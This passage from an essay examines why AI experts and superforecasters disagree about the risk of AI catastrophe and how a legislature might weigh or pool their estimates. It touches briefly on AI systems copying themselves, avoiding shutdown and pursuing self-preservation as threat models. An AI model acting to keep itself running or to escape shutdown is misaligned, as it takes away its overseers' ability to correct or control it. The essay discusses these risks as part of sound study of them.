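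Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the AI Impacts question exaggerates the danger. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since someone can think that extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. But a researcher who had never thought about extinction before being asked about it in a survey may not have a settled probability to report.

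The choice of average can also cause confusion. A few very high answers can pull up the mean without affecting the median, which is why the 2023 survey had a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. IFLScience called the 5 percent a mean. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly 3 percent, which was the AI experts' median but about eight times the superforecasters' median.

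The median can also exaggerate a change. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys it doubled, from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when AI Impacts combined three versions of its 2024 question, 51 percent of respondents gave an answer of 10 percent or more. If a few of those who answered 10 had answered 5 instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10. Researchers' concern probably did rise, but it may have risen less than the doubled median suggests.

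### Who answered

AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses to take its 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, compared with 15 percent in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A low response rate would skew the results if people who worry about AI were more or less likely to reply than others. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in her *FAQ*, noting that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4 percent.

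The authors also think the survey includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it samples from. It is hard to know how much this matters. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of those companies. Among them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50 percent. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and they admit that the sample is unrepresentative, with a disproportionate number of safety researchers.

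A self-selected group can give very different answers from researchers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among researchers in the 2023 survey.

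Selection may have affected the tournament's estimates too. About 42 percent of all its experts, but 9 percent of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement. The movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A different set of AI experts might therefore have produced a different median. This does not show that the experts' estimates were too high, because people may join such a movement when they have good reasons to worry about AI.

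### Whether the gap has narrowed

The best comparison over time is between the tournament and the 2026 LEAP survey, because both groups in both projects forecast the same kind of catastrophe. Bloomberg reported the 2026 figures used here.

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
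| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.88% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2.4% | 5% |

For 2100, the experts' median estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice as high in 2026. For 2030, the ratio fell from 35 to 3. The gap narrowed for 2050 and 2100 mainly because the experts' medians fell by more than half, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. For 2030, the experts' median hardly changed and the superforecasters' rose tenfold, even though much less time was left for a catastrophe to happen.

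The median may have fallen from 12 percent to 5 because the two groups surveyed were different, not because experts became less worried. The tournament's figure came from 30 AI experts. LEAP's panel is larger and broader. In an earlier wave it had 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Economists may worry less about AI than the people who entered a tournament on existential risk, which could lower the median even if nobody changed their mind. By contrast, the median in the AI Impacts surveys rose between 2023 and 2024. Researchers would need to put the same question to the same people again to find out whether experts' views have changed.

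Conditions also differed, since the 2022 participants spent months on a set of forecasts, argued in teams and competed for prizes, while LEAP panelists answer regular surveys. The narrowing applies only to catastrophe, because the Institute's summary of the 2026 survey has no forecast of extinction, on which the two groups were further apart in 2022.

If the 2026 medians are right, the round figures of 0.4 and 10 percent exaggerate how far the two groups differ about one event. With the round figures, the groups would disagree about whether a measure that was certain to work justified overriding the right if averting the catastrophe was worth between 10 and 250 times as much as the right. With the medians of 2.4 and 5 percent, they would disagree only if it was worth between about 20 and 42 times as much.

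Individual advisers' estimates can differ much more than the medians of their groups. In the combined results of the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26 percent of the researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 25 percent or more, while almost half put it below 10 percent. A legislature that called two of them as witnesses could easily hear estimates at least as far apart as 0.4 and 10 percent from similarly qualified people answering the same question.

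## What disagreement among experts is evidence of

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, asks what two people should believe when they do the same sum and find that their answers differ. In his example, five friends split a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20 percent tip. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they disagree, each is right about as often as the other. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other.

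It seems clear that the first friend should become much less sure of her answer of $43. She has learned that someone just as good at arithmetic got a different result, which is a sign that she may have made a mistake, even though she has no new information about the food or the tip. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines it as evidence that bears on a person's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation.

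Suppose a woman works out a sum as $43 and her friend gets $45. Christensen's rule is that each of them should judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the calculation in dispute. She can't argue that her friend must have slipped because the answer is $43, since her friend could argue the same way from $45. If they had asked in advance who would be to blame for a disagreement, both would have said that either was equally likely to be. Feeling sure of her own sum doesn't change that, because she knew beforehand that she would feel sure of it.

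Suppose the second friend says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first friend can ignore this answer because a share can't exceed the total, and checking that is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. The second friend evidently didn't check. The distance between their answers would not be a good enough reason on its own. Two advisers who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.4 percent and 10 percent are proportionally further apart than $43 and $450, but neither has a check as good as comparing a share with the total, so neither can dismiss the other just because the other's figure seems absurd.

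### How far to move towards an equal

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, under which you should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. A peer is someone about as well informed as you and about as good at judging the question. If you gave your own conclusion more weight, you could come to think yourself the better judge merely by noting your disagreements and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes. On this view, two advisers who regard each other as peers and start with estimates of 0.4 and 10 percent should both end up at about 5.2 percent.

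Christensen agrees that peers should come close to splitting the difference. Richard Feldman took a similar position in 2006, writing that equally careful people who reach opposite conclusions from the same information should suspend judgement. In Feldman (2009), he argued that the only true general rule about disagreement is to follow the evidence, though he still thought higher-order evidence could matter a great deal.

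The usual objection to the equal weight view is that it would leave us with few opinions on interesting questions, since intelligent people disagree about most of them. Elga denies that his view has this result. Christensen partly accepts it, and says that people in fields like philosophy, politics and economics should often be less confident than they are. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* also points out that some apparent peers of the view's defenders reject it, which is a reason to doubt the view if it is correct. Christensen told the philosophy site 3:16 AM that he is less confident of his position than he would be if every excellent epistemologist shared it, but probably still more confident than it allows.

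Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view for a different reason. Two advisers might ignore evidence that supports a risk of 2 percent and guess 20 and 30 percent instead. If reason required only that they split the difference, they would become reasonable as soon as they met and settled on 25 percent. Kelly objects that people should not be able to make irrational beliefs reasonable just by averaging them.

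Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that your peer disagrees. Suppose again that the evidence supports 2 percent, and one adviser says 2 and the other says 10. On the equal weight view, both should move to 6. Kelly thinks the first adviser should move less than the second, because the original evidence still supports her estimate.

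Kelly used to hold a stronger view, that someone who had judged the evidence correctly did not need to adjust their confidence at all. Christensen responded with another dinner example, in which 17 expert calculators all get $45 and one ordinary diner gets $43. It would be grossly irrational for that diner to stay just as confident, even if $43 happened to be right. The total evidence view avoids this problem because it counts the 17 opinions as evidence too.

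Kelly's view is also hard to use. The adviser who says 10 percent also thinks the evidence is on her side, and if she could tell that it wasn't, she would already have changed her mind. Kelly's defenders can reply that a theory of what is reasonable doesn't have to include instructions for applying it. They may be right, but advisers still need instructions when they have to give the legislature a figure by a deadline.

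Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, goes further than Kelly. In one of her examples, a climber carefully checks his anchor before abseiling, then gets evidence that he may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. She argues that his belief that the anchor is secure can still be rational, though most philosophers think he should stop trusting his check even if it was perfect.

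Her reason is that the rules of good reasoning would otherwise conflict. Under one rule, the climber should believe what his check supports, but under another he should give up a belief when he has strong evidence that the reasoning behind it is flawed. We could add a third rule to settle which of these takes priority, but he might then get evidence that he was misapplying it, and would need a fourth. She sees no good way to end the series, and concludes that it can sometimes be reasonable to keep a belief despite strong evidence against the reasoning that produced it.

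But nobody would want the climber to put his weight on the rope. Lasonen-Aarnio concedes that a person who ignores such warnings is unreasonable and open to criticism, although his belief may be rational in her sense. For a legislature, that concession matters more than the theory, because the people whose rights are at stake could fairly complain if it acted on a forecast while ignoring good evidence that the forecaster's methods were unreliable. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, argues that one of the arguments supporting Lasonen-Aarnio's view depends on an assumption that nobody could justify.

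These theories are mainly about what the people who disagree should think, whereas the legislature is a third party hearing its advisers disagree. If it can't assess their arguments itself, it has no initial answer to defend, and even Kelly's view gives it little reason to favour one adviser. If it can assess them, it should give more weight to the adviser with the better case.

The two advisers may not be in conflict at all. Kelly thinks people with the same evidence can sometimes hold slightly different credences and both be reasonable. Christensen replies that this helps only when the credences are close. The further apart they are, the more likely it is that at least one lies outside the reasonable range. The evidence about AI catastrophe is thin, so that range may be wide, but it would have to be very wide to include both 0.4 and 10 percent.

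### Moving a belief and unsettling it

Suppose a legislator thinks a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening, and two advisers she trusts equally then put the chance at 2 percent and 8 percent. Their average is 5 percent, so she has no obvious reason to change her estimate. But she has learned that well-informed people read the evidence very differently, so she should be readier to revise her estimate when new evidence appears. If both advisers had said 5 percent, she would have the same estimate but more reason to keep it.

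Disagreement can make a credence less stable without changing it. Christensen allows for this in a footnote, saying that evidence of a mistake may not require us to change a belief if it gives no hint of which way the mistake went. In the restaurant case the direction is obvious because the friend said $45 instead of only "check your sum". It would also be obvious to a legislator who put the risk at 5 percent and whose advisers put it at 10 and 20.

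### Whether AI experts and superforecasters are peers

Experts who disagree seldom have the same evidence and equal skill, and "AI expert" covers people who know very different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running, and it is central to many arguments that AI is dangerous. The safety researchers in the sample were less familiar with technical concepts in machine learning.

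Field found that respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents one of four short texts to read, their views barely changed.

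The survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Its results are a reason to doubt that all AI experts share the same evidence, but a poor guide to how many experts hold each view.

Superforecasters know less about AI than the experts do, but they have shown that they can forecast. Christensen's argument still applies if one group is slightly more reliable than the other. If a friend's opinion poll has a slightly smaller sample than yours and gives a different result, you should still move your estimate some way towards it. The legislature could ignore one group only if the other were much more reliable.

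The 2022 tournament offers a partial test, because some of its short-range questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did much worse.

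The two groups differed more in accuracy on AI. Both underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
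| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four lines, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These lines are closer to one test than to four, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who underrated that would have done badly on every line. We therefore can't multiply the ratios together, as we could with four independent tests, to conclude that the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1.

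The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

The most accurate forecasters on these questions disagree about the long-run danger, so the legislature can't settle the matter by listening to them. The Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend.

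The track record gives the legislature some reason to prefer the experts' forecasts about the pace of AI progress, such as how well a machine will do in an exam. It gives much less reason to prefer their forecasts about whether that progress will end in catastrophe. On that question, the two groups are close enough to peers that the legislature cannot ignore either.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

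If the two sides disagreed only because they had read different things, they should converge when they talk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023, in the project that produced the earlier estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for future events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

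| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even these small changes were partly due to outside events. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

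Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement.

On the equal weight view, both groups should have ended up somewhere near the middle. They did not, so either they did not regard each other as peers, or they did and failed to revise their opinions accordingly. Kelly and Lasonen-Aarnio would not conclude from this that both sides were unreasonable, because on their theories whether a side was reasonable depends partly on whether it had judged the original evidence correctly.

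The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, the expected gap after learning the answer was about 21.5 points, or roughly 5 percent smaller.

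That figure is an average over both possible answers, so it doesn't show how much one of them would matter. According to Karger, the sceptics thought there was about a 1 percent chance of a positive finding, but it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. For their figures to be consistent, a negative finding could lower the estimate only to about 0.09 percent.

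Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would have very bad effects and the concerned gave 40 percent. Those estimates are much closer than 0.12 and 20 percent, partly because the period is longer and partly because the question also counted outcomes short of existential catastrophe, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being.

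If the concerned group is right about 2045, edited children would again grow up too late to help. The sceptics' dates would give the children plenty of time to grow up, but the sceptics also see little danger this century.

The remaining differences were more general. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as the arrival of humans did with many large mammals.

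Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a compatible result by a different method. They used language models to split what guests on a popular technology podcast said about AI into separate premises, then compared guests who disagreed. On existential risk, the guests disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated extinction as unacceptable, but differed over how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. The models inferred many of the premises because the speakers left them unstated, so the details deserve some caution.

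The AI forecasters seem to disagree because they start from different views of how the world works, so more facts of the kind they already share may not help much. By contrast, when two diners disagree about a restaurant bill, one of them has made an arithmetic mistake, and they can settle the disagreement with a calculator.

One sceptic in the collaboration doubted that the disagreement mattered, arguing that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die called for the same policy because both were "too damn high". That is plausible for measures that cost little and infringe nobody's rights, such as testing AI systems before release, but not for every measure. In the earlier example, a measure with a 2 percent chance of averting the catastrophe was justified only if the catastrophe was at least 5 percent likely, so it would be justified at a 25 percent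 risk but not at 1 percent.

### Why counting heads misleads

If the legislature settles a dispute like this by counting the experts on each side, it needs to know whether they reached their conclusions independently. The 17 calculators who got $45 are strong evidence against the diner who got $43 if each did the sum separately. If only one of them did it and the other 16 copied the answer, their agreement is worth little more than one person's opinion.

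Many experts on AI have read the same books, worked in the same few organisations and learned from each other which arguments to take seriously. If one of those arguments is wrong, many estimates will be wrong in the same direction, even though experts don't usually copy each other's figures. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative signs for both groups was whether people in their own group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had appeared. It is sensible to learn from peers in this way, but it means that the participants' opinions are not independent.

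A formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose *n* advisers are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten advisers are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. Nobody can measure *ρ* for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what the errors are. But unless it is close to zero, a survey of thousands of researchers contains far less information than its size suggests.

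Combining opinions can still help. In the accuracy study, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which would not have happened if everyone had made the same mistakes. But the study used short-range questions on many subjects, and a shared mistake can last much longer when nobody ever learns the answer.

A separate problem is that people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to become AI safety researchers than people who think the idea is silly. We should therefore expect most safety researchers to be worried, whether the danger is large or small. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were much less likely than academics or people in industry to call catastrophic risks overstated. We would expect this result if they understand the danger better, but also if they chose the job because they were already worried.

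The organisers of the adversarial collaboration deliberately selected two groups that strongly disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts. The gap between 0.12 and 20 percent therefore does not show how common either opinion is.

Selection affects the sceptical side too. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often correct, which is why the simple no-change method did well in the tournament. People who are good at such questions may be slow to see a real break with the past, and the four AI results in the table are what we would expect if they were.

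The legislature should still not ignore any adviser, but it should ask each one how she arrived at her figure and whether she did so before or after hearing her colleagues' views. It could learn more from a safety researcher who has stopped worrying, or a superforecaster who has started, than from another witness who holds the usual opinion of their profession. But if it sought out such people, it would be selecting its evidence too.

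## One number, a range, or neither

Suppose the legislature has questioned two advisers at length and found no reason to trust one more than the other. The sceptical adviser still puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.4 percent, and the worried adviser at 10 percent. In one of the earlier examples, the catastrophe was 1,000 times as bad as infringing the right and the measure had a 2 percent chance of averting it, so the sponsors had to show a risk above 5 percent. Only the worried adviser's estimate is above that threshold.

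The legislature could combine the two figures into one number, keep them as the ends of a range, or decide that neither is worth using.

### Averaging the estimates

The simplest way to combine the figures is to take their arithmetic mean, (0.4 + 10)/2 = 5.2 percent. That is just above the threshold, so the legislature may lift the ban.

Many people who study forecasting would average the odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and 0.4 percent means odds of 1 to 249. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is

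√(1/9 × 1/249) ≈ 1/47.3.

Odds of 1 to 47.3 are a probability of about 2.1 percent, which is below the threshold, so the ban stays. The advisers said the same things in both cases, so the result depends on a choice that most legislators would leave to a statistician.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right method depends on where the numbers come from. Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several cases holds and each number is the probability of the event in one of them. For example, AI systems might be tools that people can always switch off, with a risk of 0.4 percent, or they might develop drives of their own, with a risk of 10 percent. If the legislature thinks these cases are equally likely and rules out any others, it should put the risk at 5.2 percent.

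In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) support geometric averaging when the advisers rely on the same information. When each adviser has private information, they support multiplying instead, and the result then depends heavily on the advisers' starting beliefs. Suppose both advisers started at 0.1 percent and then found independent evidence. The sceptical adviser's evidence multiplied the odds of a catastrophe by about 4, giving an estimate of 0.4 percent, and the worried adviser's multiplied them by 111, giving 10 percent. Someone with both sets of evidence should multiply the two effects, which gives a probability of about 31 percent. If both advisers had started at 1 percent and reached the same two estimates, the combined probability would be 4.2 percent. This method doesn't suit AI experts well because they share too much of their evidence, but it shows that the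 right answer can be higher than either estimate.

The case for the arithmetic mean rests partly on consistency. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example that can be adapted to an election with three candidates. Each of three pundits gives a different candidate a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent each. Averaging the log odds gives every candidate 32.5 percent, which adds up to only 97.5 percent, although one of them is sure to win. Averaging the probabilities gives each candidate a third. We could rescale the log-odds results to add up to 100 percent, but then a candidate's chance would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

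Dietrich and List describe a theorem that also favours arithmetic averages. It has two conditions: the group's probability for any event must depend only on what its members think about that event, and the group must adopt any opinion that all its members share. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only arithmetic averages meet both conditions, though some members can have more weight than others. Dietrich and List think this makes the method fair to the members but doesn't make it a good way to find the truth. The method is also limited because each member's weight must be the same for every event. The legislature might want to trust AI experts more about the pace of progress and both groups equally about catastrophe, but using different weights for different events can produce inconsistent probabilities.

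The geometric method has a better record on real forecasts, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), perhaps because it gives more weight to very low probabilities. The arithmetic and geometric methods can produce very different results. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of those two extremes is 5 percent, and would hardly change if the lower estimate were 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about one in a million.

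Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 billion may know something important, or may have chosen the number without much thought. Geometric averaging lets a careless answer pull the result down without limit. Arithmetic averaging has the opposite fault in our example. The worried adviser's 10 percent makes the average at least 5 percent, so the sceptical adviser can't bring it below the threshold even by saying zero.

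The better record of averaging odds is also hard to apply here. The study that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites used questions about geopolitics, which have known answers. Averaging odds gives results closer to 0 or 100 percent than averaging probabilities does, so it will tend to do better when forecasters are underconfident, but nobody knows whether forecasters of an AI catastrophe are.

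The arithmetic mean also suits a legislature that needs a number for a decision, because it can weight each estimate by how likely it is to be right. The economist Martin Weitzman imagined two equally credible advisers who disagree about whether you need fire insurance, and asked whether you should flip a coin. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) adds figures, in a version where you trust one adviser more. Insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to you if the house burned down. One adviser, whom you think 60 percent likely to be right, puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000. The other, whom you think 40 percent likely to be right, puts it at 1 in 1,000. If you followed only the adviser you trust more, the insurance would be worth $50 a year and you wouldn't buy it. Weighting both estimates makes it worth 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500 = $230 a year, so you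 should buy it.

The homeowner risks only her own $200, while the legislature would be giving up something that belongs to the child. That may justify a higher threshold, but it doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe. If the legislature is unsure which adviser's view of the world is correct, the arithmetic mean fits its situation better, and 5.2 percent is more defensible than 2.1 percent.

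It is still a poor basis for lifting the ban, because the result depends on a difference in trust too small for anyone to measure. If the legislature trusted the sceptical adviser slightly more, by 53 to 47, the average would fall to 4.9 percent and the ban would stay.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

A legislature that prefers one adviser's figure still has to consider that the argument behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

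P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Here P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

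Ord and colleagues were thinking of particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. At a conference on global catastrophic risks, a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). People make reasoning errors much more often than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also mention a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

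They divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. Suppose the sceptical adviser's argument has a 99 percent chance of using an adequate theory, a 97 percent chance of using an adequate model if the theory is adequate, and a 99 percent chance of containing no mistakes in calculation. Multiplying these gives about 95 percent, which leaves a 5 percent chance of a flaw. If the risk is 10 percent when the argument is flawed, the formula gives

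0.4% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05 = 0.88%.

A 5 percent chance of error has more than doubled the estimate. The calculation is another arithmetic average, which gives 95 percent of the weight to the sceptical adviser's figure and 5 percent to the worried adviser's.

The same correction can lower a high estimate. Suppose the worried adviser's argument has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 0.4 percent if it is. Then her 10 percent becomes

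10% × 0.7 + 0.4% × 0.3 = 7.12%.

Her estimate would fall below the 5 percent threshold if the chance of a flaw were above about 52 percent. Ord and colleagues focus on tiny probabilities because a small chance of error makes little difference to a figure like 10 percent. But arguments about future AI systems are less secure than calculations in physics, and a sceptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments might well think this one is more likely than not to be flawed.

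The formula is easy to misuse by putting in a large number for the risk if the argument fails. titotal gives the example of a man who knows nothing about volcanoes. Asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years, he thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Likewise, a flaw in the sceptical adviser's argument would only remove one reason for thinking the danger is small. There might be other reasons, so the flaw wouldn't show that the danger is 10 percent.

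The legislature should also ask whether an adviser has already adjusted her estimate for the chance that her argument is wrong. An adviser's estimate can include that chance, while the probability implied by the argument alone can't fully do so. A superforecaster who says 0.4 percent may privately think that her main argument implies 0.1 percent and have raised the figure in case she is wrong. If the legislature raises it again for the same reason, it counts the possibility of error twice.

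### How much evidence lies behind a number

Two engineers each put the chance that a rocket will fail at 5 percent. One has watched 20 launches and seen one failure, while the other has watched 1,000 and seen 50. The next launch fails. If both go by the frequencies they have seen, the first engineer's estimate rises to 9.5 percent and the second's to 5.1 percent.

The two engineers' original probabilities were the same but rested on very different amounts of evidence. John Maynard Keynes called this amount the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but on his account relevant evidence always adds weight. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce connects weight with resilience, the tendency of a credence to remain stable when new evidence arrives. The second engineer's credence is more resilient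 than the first's.

Combining opinions can hide the weight of the evidence behind them, even when it gives a sensible probability. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same opinions about a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100, so together they have seen 100 heads in 200. If they take the geometric average of their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin, they end up with the same opinions as someone who has seen 50 heads in 100. Pettigrew and Weisberg observe that this gets the direction of the evidence right but understates its strength.

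Keynes was understandably unsure how the weight of evidence should affect decisions. If you have to bet on the rocket today, with no chance to learn more, an estimate of 5 percent should lead you to the same bet whichever engineer gives it. Weight becomes important when you can wait and learn more before betting.

Suppose the legislature gives each adviser an equal chance of being right, so its credence is 5.2 percent. As before, infringing the right is a harm of 1, the catastrophe is a harm of 1,000 and the measure has a 2 percent chance of averting it. Lifting the ban now has an expected benefit of 0.052 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1.04, or 0.04 after subtracting the harm of the infringement. Now suppose research will show within a year which adviser is right. The legislature will then lift the ban if the worried adviser is right, for a net gain of 1, and otherwise keep it, for a gain of 0. Waiting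 is therefore worth 0.5 on average, more than ten times as much as acting now. The legislature should wait unless the delay would cause a harm greater than 0.46, almost half the harm of infringing the right.

But the research has to be able to settle the question. In the adversarial collaboration, answering one of the most useful questions the participants could find was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. A legislature shouldn't keep postponing a decision in the hope of evidence that nobody knows how to get.

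Dale Nance, a law professor, applies the idea of weight to trials in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016). He separates how strongly the evidence favours one side from whether the court has enough evidence to decide. When evidence is thin, he thinks a court should ask whether someone could reasonably have produced more, given what it would cost to get, rather than demand a higher probability. That helps with the rodeo case, where suing a spectator on attendance figures seems wrong partly because the organisers made so little effort to find out who had paid.

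The sponsors of embryo editing would face the same question. It would be unreasonable to fault them for having no past AI catastrophe to cite, but they could commission research on whether more intelligent people are better at making AI safe. A legislature that followed Nance could refuse to decide until they had.

### Keeping both ends of the range

Averaging estimates of 0.4 and 10 percent gives 5.2 percent, which doesn't show how far apart the estimates were. The legislature could avoid this by adopting an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a range of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew include this approach in their survey of ways to pool opinions. Reporting a range seems more honest than giving a single figure when there is little evidence, but the legislature then needs a rule for acting on the range.

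One rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. With the figures we have been using, each option's expected loss is greatest if the risk is 10 percent. At that risk, keeping the ban means an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Lifting it reduces the expected loss from the catastrophe to 98 but adds 1 for the infringement, for a total of 99, so the rule favours lifting the ban.

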